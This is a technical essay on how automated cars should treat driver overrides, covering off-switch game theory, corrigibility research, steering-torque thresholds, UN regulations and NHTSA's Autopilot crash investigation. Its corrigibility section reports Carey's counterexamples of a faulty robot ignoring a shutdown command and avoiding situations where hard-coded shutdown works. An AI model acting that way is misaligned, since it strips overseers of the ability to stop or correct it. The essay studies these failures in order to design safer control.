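When a driver does act, the controls they leave unused are also informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) observes that someone who turns a robot off has also chosen not to correct it or speak to it, which suggests that turning it off suited the situation better. By the same reasoning, a driver who switches the assistance off when one tap would have lowered the set speed probably thinks a small correction isn't enough. But drivers with only a second to react may just use the nearest control, and then the choice means little.

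Researchers have also looked for evidence from passengers, who have no controls. In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 15 passengers in a simulator, for 45 hours in all. They trained a network to recognise when a dangerous manoeuvre, such as another car cutting in, had begun. Its balanced accuracy, the average of theRates at which it correctly identified dangerous and safe periods, was 85.0% for people whose recordings it had learned from and 64.9% for people new to it. If those two rates are equal, the likelihood ratios are about 5.7 and 1.8. Starting from an estimate of 0.001, a signal from a passenger the network had learned from would raise the estimate just above the braking threshold, while a signal from a new passenger would leave it well below. The team did not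 study how a car should respond to the signal.

### The off-switch game

In the examples so far, the driver's pedal always worked and only the estimate was in question. A separate body of theory asks whether a machine that tries to do what is best for a person has any reason to let that person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, set this up as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. The action is worth $U$ to the human, and the robot is unsure what $U$ is. Its incentive to wait is

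$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets an action worth $U$ go ahead. The first term is what the robot expects if the human decides. The second is the best it can expect by deciding alone.

Suppose a car stuck behind a tractor on a two-lane road is about to overtake. If the oncoming lane is clear, overtaking is worth +1. If it isn't, overtaking is worth −5, perhaps because the car has to swerve back in. The software estimates a 0.9 probability that the lane is clear. It can overtake regardless of what the driver does, or it can let the driver cancel with the brake.

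| Software's probabilities (clear, not clear) | Overtake regardless | Defer to a driver who never errs | Defer to a driver who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.798 |

Suppose a planned overtake has a 0.9 probability of being good, which is worth 1, and a 0.1 probability of being bad, which is worth −5. Overtaking regardless of the driver's input is then worth 0.40 on average. A driver who errs 20% of the time cancels a fifth of the good overtakes and lets through a fifth of the bad ones, so deferring is worth $0.9\times0.8\times1+0.1\times0.2\times(-5)=0.62$. Deferring would still be better if the driver were wrong up to about 36% of the time. If the car instead estimates the probabilities as 0.999 and 0.001, deferring to the same driver appears to lower the average by about 0.2, and the car would defer only to someone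 who erred less than once in 200 decisions. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a car that overtakes regardless averages 0.40 instead of 0.62, while expecting 0.994.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove two general results. If the human never errs, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. This holds even for a very confident robot, as the 0.999 in the table illustrates. The other result allows for human error and assumes that the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

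$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the action, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done. As the robot becomes more certain, $\sigma^2$ shrinks towards zero, and so does the benefit of waiting. This leaves only the loss the robot would expect if its off switch were triggered at random, for instance by lightning.

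Later work has loosened the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

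Making a car as unsure of itself as possible would be a mistake. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell's team, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. With more uncertainty, it deferred more and achieved less. As an example of when a machine shouldn't defer, the team describes a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

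Two of the game's assumptions fit driving badly. The first is that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If so, a driver who allowed the +1 overtake 80% of the time would allow the −5 one about once in a thousand times. Inattentive drivers don't behave like that, as the two Ford crashes showed. The second is that waiting for the human does no harm, but at 70 mph a car travels about 31 metres in each second it waits.

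### When obeying costs value, and when the model is wrong

A car that always obeys its driver will repeat the driver's mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that a robot that acts on what it infers a person wants from all their orders so far does at least as well on average as one that follows each order literally, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. They say a car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

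The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people care about. The same team also ran simulations in which the model was wrong. A robot whose model included irrelevant features of the task obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model left out features that mattered obeyed too little, and could do worse than if it had always followed orders. A car whose software doesn't model black ice is in the second robot's position when the driver brakes on it.

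Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten, in their simulation) and checks how often its model, given each order, would have selected the same action. If the model's action often differs from the order, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this recovered much of the loss.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes how a robot could pass the test and still act badly. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot learns a person's goals by observing them. The off-switch game is based on it.) Suppose the robot's software records a good action and a bad action as the same action, and the human always orders the good one. The robot's predictions look perfect, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action forever.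 A car could have the same fault if it logged every brake press as "driver wants less speed". It might predict presses well without ever registering that the driver made some of them because of trucks.

Carey argues mainly through a set of small games. In one, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot counts the −50 as a gain. In 5% of games, therefore, the robot takes the −50 action whatever anyone tells it, and these games alone lower the average score by 2.5. Since no game can yield more than 2, the average is below zero however well the human plays. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the command. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command,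 the human can average 0.9. That gain disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works.

These worked counterexamples show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separately verified module, not on the rest of the software being right. Similarly, under the UNECE rule on hard braking, the system releases speed control whether or not it detects a hazard. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach within the software by giving safety objectives strict priority over the task. The system uses the task reward only to choose among actions that the safety objectives allow.

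The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. On the road, each side has information the other lacks. For example, the driver sees a police officer waving traffic to the left, and the radar picks up a motorcycle in the driver's blind spot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely decide alone. Otherwise, the robot's best policy may be to defer to the human in some situations and not in others, even when the human is perfectly rational.

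In their example, an assistant runs code to delete files. The human knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and the assistant has information about which of the two its code suits. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, for a payoff of −1, but new code on the old system crashes the computer, for a payoff of −5. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average is 1.75. Asking is worth it when a mistake would do a lot of harm. They also found cases in which giving the human more information made the assistant defer less, so a better display for the driver wouldn't necessarily make a car yield more often.

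*Human Control* (2023) proves a version of the shutdown result under four conditions, two of which rarely hold in a car. The human must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the machine must know what the human has observed. A gaze camera roughly shows where the driver looked, but not what the driver saw.

### How robots learn from being pushed

Research on robot arms deals more directly with what a machine should learn from a correction. A standard arm controller gives way when someone pushes the arm, returns to the planned path when they let go, and learns nothing from the push. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that such a robot remains as confident in its original path as it was before the push.

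Their alternative treats a push as evidence about what the person wants. The robot scores behaviour with a reward function

$$r=\theta\cdot\phi-\lambda\lVert u_h\rVert^2$$

in which $\phi$ lists features of the task, such as how high a mug is above the table, and $\theta$ holds the weight the person gives to each. The last term is the effort of pushing, $u_h$. Because people would rather not make the effort, a push suggests that something is wrong. The robot estimates the path that the push seems to ask for and compares its features with those of the planned path. It then shifts the weights towards the features the push favoured and replans the rest of the movement. If someone presses the arm down because it is carrying the mug too high, it stays low after they let go.

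People can rarely change one thing at a time. Pressing the arm down may also tilt the mug, and a robot that learns from every change will treat the tilt as intentional. Losey and colleagues reduce this unintended learning by updating only the feature that best matches the correction. In their simulations, the fast method did about as well as a full solution computed offline. In a study with a seven-jointed arm, participants taught it the task and preferred it to an arm that didn't learn. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) adds that a person's corrections are often connected, so a robot should interpret them together. A driver who brakes, steers left and brakes again at roadworks is probably reacting to one obstruction.

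This method is hard to apply to cars because the robot learns what a person prefers, whereas a driver's correction may be about what is on the road. Suppose the software treats every leftward swerve as a preference for driving further left. If the driver swerves round a truck that the sensors missed, the car will then keep further left on empty roads and still not detect the truck.

### When no explanation fits

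Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't show when all the available explanations are bad. Suppose a driver swerves hard and the car has two explanations, that the driver wants to take the next exit or that the driver prefers larger gaps, and initially assigns each a probability of 50%. A driver who wanted the exit would swerve like that one time in 1,000, and one who preferred larger gaps would do so two times in 1,000. The update raises the probability of the larger-gap explanation to 67%, although it explains the swerve almost as badly as the exit does.

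If we add a third possibility, "something the software doesn't know about", with a starting probability of 10%, and assume it would produce such a swerve 5% of the time, its probability after the swerve is 79%. The exact figure depends on numbers that nobody can know well, but the system can now register that its usual explanations have failed.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this more systematically. For each possible set of preferences $\theta$, their robot also estimates a number $\beta$, which measures how well those preferences account for what the person did:

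$$P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta\,C_\theta(u)}$$

$C_\theta(u)$ is the cost of the person's action $u$ if $\theta$ is what they care about. At a high $\beta$, the person almost always chooses low-cost actions. At a $\beta$ of zero, the action looks random and carries no information about $\theta$. The robot updates its beliefs about $\theta$ and $\beta$ together. If the most likely $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the input.

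The team tested this on a robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, which the robot could represent, and ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right explanation. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, confidence was low for every explanation. In a further study, another 12 people corrected the arm while it moved. Estimating $\beta$ rather than assuming a fixed value brought the arm significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the robot could not represent the feature being corrected, but made no significant difference when it could.

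The method can fail when a known feature happens to vary with an unknown one. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also moved the cup away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Similarly, if a driver slows for an unseen pedestrian on a bend, a car could wrongly become confident that the driver likes to take bends slowly. Bobu and colleagues found that more varied demonstrations could lower misplaced confidence, but a car may get only one correction before it reaches the pedestrian.

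The robot-arm studies suggest different responses to input that the robot can't explain. A robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask, while one that only receives occasional corrections could discard the input and carry on. Discarding it would be dangerous on the road, because a hazard the car hasn't detected is one of the most likely reasons for a correction it can't explain. It would be safer for the car to treat the input as a sign that its model of the road may be incomplete, and to raise its estimate of the probability of a hazard. The arm studies offer no direct evidence on how well this would work, because they assumed that the robot knew where every object was.

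### From the estimate to the brakes

None of these studies tested a production car. The results on deferring are theorems about simplified games, and the learning methods come from simulations and small laboratory studies with robot arms. The studies don't describe any car on sale that updates its estimate of the road this way when the driver intervenes, but manufacturers disclose so little about their software that one could exist without outsiders knowing.

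A correct update helps only if the planner acts on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examined a driving model that combines vision, language and action. In matched pairs of simulated scenes, researchers could tell from the model's internal state whether a hazard was present, with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another test, a vehicle near the model's car came to a sudden stop, and in 24 of the scenes the car had to brake to avoid it. The model drove about 2 m/s slower than when the other vehicle kept moving, but it still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of those 24 scenes.

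## Telling a real override from an accidental one

The software must recognise a driver's input as deliberate before that input can change the car's estimate or its course. For the first tenth of a second, an arm slumping onto the steering wheel can produce the same sensor reading as an arm starting a swerve. Nobody is steering if the software gives up control to the slumping arm, but if it keeps control during the swerve, it resists the driver's steering.

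### What the sensors measure

In a typical car with electric power steering, the column below the wheel contains a torsion bar, a thin metal rod that twists slightly when one end turns and the other resists. A sensor measures the twist to determine the torque, or turning force, in newton metres (Nm). If a driver pulls the rim of a wheel with a 19 cm radius using 10 newtons of force, about the weight of a litre of water, the torque is 1.9 Nm.

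The torque sensor can't show what twisted the torsion bar. An arm hanging from one side of the wheel with a weight of two kilograms produces 3.7 Nm for as long as it stays there. A pothole can twist the bar from the other end with nobody touching the wheel, because the heavy rim lags behind the sudden movement below it. A second sensor measures the wheel's angle, but the torque usually shows an override first, because a driver can push quite hard against the steering motor before the angle changes much.

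Overrides are simpler to detect at the pedals. The software compares the acceleration the driver requests with what the system is commanding, and measures braking by pedal travel or hydraulic pressure. The UN rules let a driver override speed control by braking harder than the system does, without setting a minimum pedal force. There is less need for a minimum because a foot that slips onto the brake slows the car, which is usually a milder mistake than leaving it unsteered.

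Some steering wheels also contain a capacitive sensor, which detects a hand by its effect on an electric field in the rim. It detects contact, but not whether the driver means to take over. Cars without one can use the torque sensor to detect both hands, from small torques, and overrides, from larger ones. The driver then has to apply enough torque to register a hand, but not enough to switch off the steering assistance. Someone who answers a "hands on the wheel" reminder with a hard tug may accidentally switch it off.

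### A rule with three parts

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver may look away until the car issues a transition demand. Under paragraph 6.3.1, the driver overrides the system by steering when the steering input exceeds "a reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". The threshold must specify a force and a duration, and vary with criteria that include the driver's attentiveness.

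Under paragraph 6.3.1.1, a driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or moving their head mainly towards the driving task. The paragraphs give no figures for force or duration, and they don't specify whether attentiveness should raise or lower the threshold. The manufacturer chooses the values and justifies them to the technical service, the body that tests cars for approval. Lowering the threshold for an attentive driver makes more sense, because that driver is more likely to have meant the input and more able to steer once the system stops steering.

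A simple version of such a rule, with invented values, looks like this:

```
every 10 milliseconds:
    if the driver is attentive:
        limit = 3.5 Nm,  hold = 0.2 s
    otherwise:
        limit = 5.0 Nm,  hold = 0.4 s

    if torque > limit:  timer = timer + 0.01 s
    otherwise:          timer = 0

    if timer >= hold:   release the steering
```

| Input | Torque and duration | Result if attentive | Result if inattentive |
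|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt from a pothole | 6 Nm for 0.05 s | No release | No release |
| Knock from a knee | 5.5 Nm for 0.3 s | Release after 0.2 s | No release |
| Resting arm | 3.7 Nm for 20 s | Release after 0.2 s | No release |
| Swerve | 8 Nm for 1 s | Release after 0.2 s | Release after 0.4 s |

The duration test filters out jolts from potholes, and the force test filters out the weight of a resting arm, but only at the higher limit. Both tests also hinder a real override. At 70 mph, the car travels about 6 metres during the shorter hold and 12.5 metres during the longer one, and the motor resists the driver's attempt to swerve the whole way.

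The attentiveness check works only if the camera-based monitor classifies the driver correctly. In the Philadelphia crash, the monitor classified a driver as attentive when she was probably using a phone. A car with this rule would have given her the lower limit, making an accidental release easier. The monitor can also be too slow to recognize that a driver is attentive again. For Level 2 systems, UNECE requires an inattentive driver to look back at a relevant part of the road scene for at least 200 milliseconds before the monitor counts them as visually attentive. If a car used that definition to set its steering limit, a driver who looked up from a phone and swerved at once would face the higher limit for the first 200 milliseconds.

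Under Regulation 157, steering, braking or accelerating switches the whole system off only if the driver is holding the wheel. A driver who brakes with no hand on the wheel therefore takes over the speed while the car keeps steering, and a pedal press above a set threshold makes the car issue a transition demand at once. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, and the regulation suggests requiring a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The design must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering when using the switch, for instance by putting it on the wheel.

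### The 50-newton cap

Regulation 171, the UNECE rule for Level 2 systems, caps the steering override threshold at 50 N of force at the driver's hands. On a wheel of 19 cm radius, that is 9.5 Nm of torque, roughly what a five-kilogram weight would produce if it hung from the side of the rim. A smaller wheel lowers the torque limit in proportion.

A draft of an older steering regulation required designers to suppress "excessive intervention" so that drivers could still steer, but it set no numerical limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016) records that OICA, the international carmakers' association, proposed objective thresholds for safe override instead. A test engineer can check a numerical threshold by pulling the steering wheel rim with a force gauge. The 50 N cap prevents a car from resisting the driver too much, but a manufacturer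 could still choose a threshold so low that a resting arm exceeds it.

The cap comes from the regulation's original 2024 text, and both regulations have changed since. A first set of amendments to Regulation 171 became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises them as allowing manoeuvres that the system starts itself and letting some cars operate without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. It mentions no change to the override limits, though it lists clarifications. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports a second set, adopted in June 2026.

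In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed new driver assistance rules that would let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). Norway objected that the hands-off extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When the driver's hands are off the wheel, the car has no steady grip to compare a new torque with, so it has to determine whether the first touch is a deliberate grab or an accidental knock from an elbow.

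Recent changes to Regulation 157 seem to leave its steering threshold unchanged. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), one supplement deals mainly with lane changes and the system's status after the engine starts. Another exempts lane-keeping systems already approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that the new regulation, also adopted in June 2026, requires systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A manufacturer whose system is approved under it will therefore not have to meet Regulation 157's paragraph 6.3.1.

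### Choosing the threshold

How well a threshold works depends on how often each kind of input occurs. As an invented example, suppose a fleet records 1,000 accidental contacts with the wheel and 50 deliberate attempts to steer. The accidental torques average 1.5 Nm with a standard deviation of 1 Nm, and the deliberate ones average 6 Nm with a standard deviation of 2 Nm. Both are normally distributed, and every contact lasts long enough to pass the duration test.

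| Threshold (Nm) | Accidental releases per 1,000 contacts | Deliberate attempts resisted, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 309 | 1 |
| 3 | 67 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 15 |
| 9.5 | 0 | 48 |

A driver who meets resistance can still override the system by pushing harder. But that takes time, and if the motor then suddenly stops resisting, the force the driver has built up against it may throw the car sideways. The last row shows that a car requiring the legal maximum of 9.5 Nm would resist nearly all of these drivers at first, which makes that maximum a poor design target.

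At 3 Nm, both error rates are 6.7%, but 67 of the 114 releases are accidental because accidental contacts are twenty times as common as deliberate ones in this fleet. An engineer who tested the threshold on equal numbers of each would miss this problem.

The attentiveness check allows two limits, such as 3.5 Nm for attentive drivers and 5 Nm for inattentive ones. If inattentive drivers make 800 of the 1,000 accidental contacts and only five of the 50 deliberate attempts, the fleet has about five accidental releases and six resisted attempts, slightly fewer of each than with a single limit of 4 Nm. The larger gain is for inattentive drivers, whose accidental releases fall from about five to about 0.2 per 1,000 accidental contacts across the fleet. Almost all the remaining releases happen to people who are watching the road and can correct the car.

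This is worse for drivers who look up late and have the least time, because the car resists 31% of their deliberate attempts to take over, compared with 16% under the single limit. If the camera wrongly rates an inattentive driver as attentive, the chance that an accidental contact releases the steering rises from 0.02% to 2.3%.

A pull too weak to release the steering can still count as evidence when the software updates its estimate of a hazard.

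### 956 Autopilot crashes

Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. A driver could cancel Autosteer with the steering wheel and leave the cruise control running. NHTSA examined the consequences of this, among other things, in engineering analysis EA22002, which ran from June 2022 to 25 April 2024 and covered about two million cars.

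NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) starts with 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators studied 446 in detail, using video, data logs and crash recorders. For the other 510, which manufacturers must report under a standing order, they relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions, with video and logs for some.

| How NHTSA sorted the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
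|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Inadvertent steering override, with cruise control still on | 111 | 0 |
| Crash involving the beta version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
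| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three groups. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), describes the other 489 as crashes that had insufficient data, were another vehicle's fault, happened without Autopilot in use, or were otherwise unrelated to the investigation.

Inadvertent overrides therefore account for nearly a quarter of the 467 crashes. Investigators analyzed 55 of the 111 in detail and described two patterns. In one, the driver's steering exceeded the override threshold and the car drifted out of its lane. In the other, intermittent steering inputs added up to a change of heading, and the car generally ran off the road. In 43 of the 55, the crash happened less than five seconds after the override.

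Five seconds is plenty of time for an attentive driver but very little for an inattentive one. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is travelling at 70 mph in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, and the accidental push leaves it pointing one degree off course. It drifts sideways at about half a metre a second and reaches the lane marking in 1.6 seconds. The cruise control holds the speed, so the driver doesn't feel the car slow down, which might have been the clearest sign that something had changed.

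NHTSA writes only that drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated" Autosteer. It inferred this from what the cars recorded and what happened next. The inference is reasonable for most of the group, because a driver who knowingly takes the wheel seldom leaves the road within five seconds. A few of these drivers may have meant to steer and then lost control. The agency names inattention, coupled with Autopilot's design, as the key contributor. These crashes were less severe than the frontal ones. None of the 111 was fatal, and the detailed analysis lists one injury among its 55.

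The figures on how long a hazard was visible apply to frontal crashes. Investigators could measure this time in 109 of the 143 they studied in detail.

| Time for which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. NHTSA also looked at 135 incidents in which it could identify the driver's response. In 82% of them the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. In one fatal crash it describes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive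 driver would have seen the truck in time. In crashes like these, there was mostly no driver input for the car to misinterpret.

NHTSA also test-drove cars with Autopilot and with competing Level 2 systems. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering by hand, and if they persisted, Autosteer switched off. The other systems suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

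Autopilot both resisted drivers and released control by accident, because small steering inputs met resistance and larger ones switched off automated steering completely. Suspending assistance while the driver steers and resuming it afterwards removes some of the trade-off between these faults. An accidental release then ends by itself, so the threshold for release can be lower, and a driver can nudge the car away from a lorry without having to switch anything back on. But if the driver steers round a stopped truck that the sensors missed and then relaxes their grip, the resumed assistance may steer the car back towards it.

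We can't tell from NHTSA's investigation how often drivers override Autosteer by accident, or how often crashes follow. Tesla's cars mostly sent crash data only when an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device had fired, and NHTSA found that airbags fire in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A car that slid into a verge at modest speed could easily be missing from the data. Nobody outside Tesla can count how often drivers cancelled Autosteer by accident, noticed and kept steering. Most of the other manufacturers relied on customers to report crashes, so NHTSA did not compare companies by simple crash counts. It based its case on individual crashes and on tests of the cars.

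### The recall

NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla several times in late 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V838 for every model it had built with any version of Autopilot. According to the agency, Tesla stated in the filing that "in certain circumstances" the prominence and scope of the system's controls may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse. The remedy was to make driver warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion, in which a driver is mistaken about which functions are on.

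NHTSA was harsher, calling Tesla an industry outlier for pairing weak checks on driver attention with a system that drivers could use very freely. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. The agency says its analysis is consistent with Tesla's filing, but as NHTSA describes it, the filing concerns misuse by drivers, while the agency also blames the design for making that misuse foreseeable.

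Reducing mode confusion can help with inadvertent overrides, because a driver who learns at once that Autosteer has disengaged can steer. But the remedy NHTSA describes does not change the torque at which Autosteer disengages or the fact that cruise control stays on afterwards. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess how well the remedy works. As of April 2024, the query was open and had produced no findings.

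### What stays on when the steering lets go

The UN rules address part of this problem by restricting what a car may do after its automation switches off. Paragraph 6.2.6 of Regulation 157 bars the car from changing automatically to any other function that continuously controls speed or steering. Paragraph 5.5.2.2 of Regulation 171 has almost the same ban, but it applies only when the driver switches the system to "off" mode. Neither ban covers every override, and the two regulations treat a turn of the wheel very differently.

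| Driver's action | Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Regulation 171 (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the off switch | System off; no automatic change to another continuous function | Same |
| Steers past the threshold, holding the wheel | System off, so the ban applies | Steering assistance yields; speed control need not stop |
| Brakes harder than the system, holding the wheel | System off, so the ban applies | Speed control yields until the driver reactivates it; steering assistance need not stop |
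| Brakes harder than the system, hands off the wheel | Speed control yields; the car keeps steering | Speed control yields; steering assistance need not stop |

The table leaves out imminent collisions and serious failures, for which Regulation 157 has exceptions. Whether a car should ever overrule a driver whose override it has recognised is a question of authority rather than detection.

If the driver was holding the wheel, a car that behaved as Autopilot did in the 111 crashes would therefore appear to break Regulation 157, because turning the wheel would switch the system off but leave the cruise control running. It would not necessarily break Regulation 171. According to that regulation's introduction, a system can be expected to drop temporarily to controlling only speed or only steering, which counts as a change from Level 2 to Level 1. This comparison is only about design, because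 neither regulation governs cars sold in the United States.

Switching everything off has drawbacks too. A car that loses speed control on a busy motorway slows down, possibly with a lorry close behind, and switching off cruise control does not help an inattentive driver steer. Regulation 157 eases the change by allowing a corrective steering function to fade out gradually, so that the driver gets used to steering again, and by keeping emergency braking and stability control available. It also requires a visible signal whenever the system switches off, and a sound unless an audible transition demand came first. If the car is drifting towards the lane marking, an inattentive driver has perhaps a second after the sound to look up and correct the steering.

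The recorder required by Regulation 157 would help investigators with only part of the question NHTSA faced. It must log how the driver switched the system off, whether by steering, braking, accelerating or using the switch, and whether the system suppressed an input. The minimum record contains the event, its cause, the software version and a time accurate to within a second. It need not include the steering torque or where the driver was looking, which are the best evidence of whether the driver meant to steer.

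Regulation 171 contains one safeguard that fits accidental releases well, though it was written for speeding. If a driver overrides the system and exceeds the speed at which it may assist, the manufacturer must keep the car controllable, for example by not ending steering assistance while the driver's hands are off the wheel. A designer could apply the same test after any steering override. If the torque came from a knee and the rim sensor detected no hand, the car would resume lane centring immediately and sound an alert. If the sensor detected a hand, the car would leave the steering to the driver and not offer to help again until the steady grip ended.

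## Deciding who controls the car when driver and system disagree

After recognising an override as deliberate, the software must decide how much of it to carry out. It can yield at once, share control, resist or refuse. Two invented cases show how these responses differ. In both, a driver on a motorway steers firmly to the left. In the missed-truck case, the driver has seen a stopped truck that the sensors missed, and the left lane is empty. In the hidden-motorcycle case, the road ahead is clear, but a motorcycle is in the driver's blind spot on the left.

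| Policy | What the car does | Missed truck | Hidden motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Follows the driver at once | Avoids the truck | Hits the motorcycle |
| Share | Combines the driver's steering with its own | Moves over partly and may clip the truck | Drifts towards the motorcycle, but less far |
| Resist | Keeps to its path until the driver pushes hard enough | Avoids the truck if enough time is left | Gives the driver a moment to notice |
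| Refuse | Blocks an input that it calculates would cause a collision | Avoids the truck, because the left lane is empty | Stays in its lane |

Refusing is the best choice here only because the sensors see everything on the left. Refusing does much worse if the truck and the motorcycle are both there, or if the motorcycle is a false detection.

### Yielding at once

A car that yields to the driver stops commanding a control as soon as the driver's input on that control counts as an override. Paragraph 5.5.3.4.1 of UNECE Regulation 171 requires this of Level 2 systems. The system may stay active during the override, as long as the driver's input takes priority.

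Yielding is also the easiest policy to build correctly. It doesn't depend on the software's estimate of the road, so the driver can still take over if the system misses a truck or has the wrong confidence figure. Engineers can test much of it on a stationary car by pulling the wheel and pressing the pedals.

The weakness of always yielding to the driver is that the car carries out mistakes as well as corrections. For example, if a driver floors the accelerator instead of the brake, the car accelerates as hard as it can. In the off-switch game, a model of whether a robot should let a human switch it off, deferring to the human stops being worthwhile once the human errs often enough. A car that always yields does so no matter how often the driver errs.

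### Sharing control by blending commands

A car can instead follow a weighted average of the driver's command and its own:

$$u=a\,u_{\text{driver}}+(1-a)\,u_{\text{system}}$$

Here $u$ is a steering angle or a rate of braking, and $a$ is the driver's share of control, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Blending avoids abrupt changes of control, and it can be more accurate than either the driver or the system when their errors are small and go in different directions. If the driver steers slightly left of the middle of the lane and the system slightly right, the average can be closer to the middle than either.

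The hard part is setting $a$. In 2013, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa proposed that for robot arms that a person guides remotely, $a$ should depend on the robot's confidence. The robot predicts what the person is reaching for, and the more confident it is in that prediction, the larger its share of the command. Someone struggling to line up a gripper with a cup gets a lot of help when the robot is confident that the cup is the goal, and little when the goal could equally be the bottle next to the cup.

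In that scheme, confidence means how sure the system is about what the person wants. A car using the same idea would probably rely on how sure it is about its perception of the road. If it were confident but wrong, it would take control away from the driver, the one person who could correct the mistake.

Suppose the software sets $a$ to one minus its confidence that the lane is clear. The car is travelling at 70 mph, and its sensors have missed a truck stopped 100 metres ahead. The driver brakes at 8 m/s², while the system commands no braking.

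| Confidence that the lane is clear | Driver's share, $a$ | Actual braking (m/s²) | Speed on reaching the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 30 mph |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 57 mph |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 67 mph |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 69 mph |

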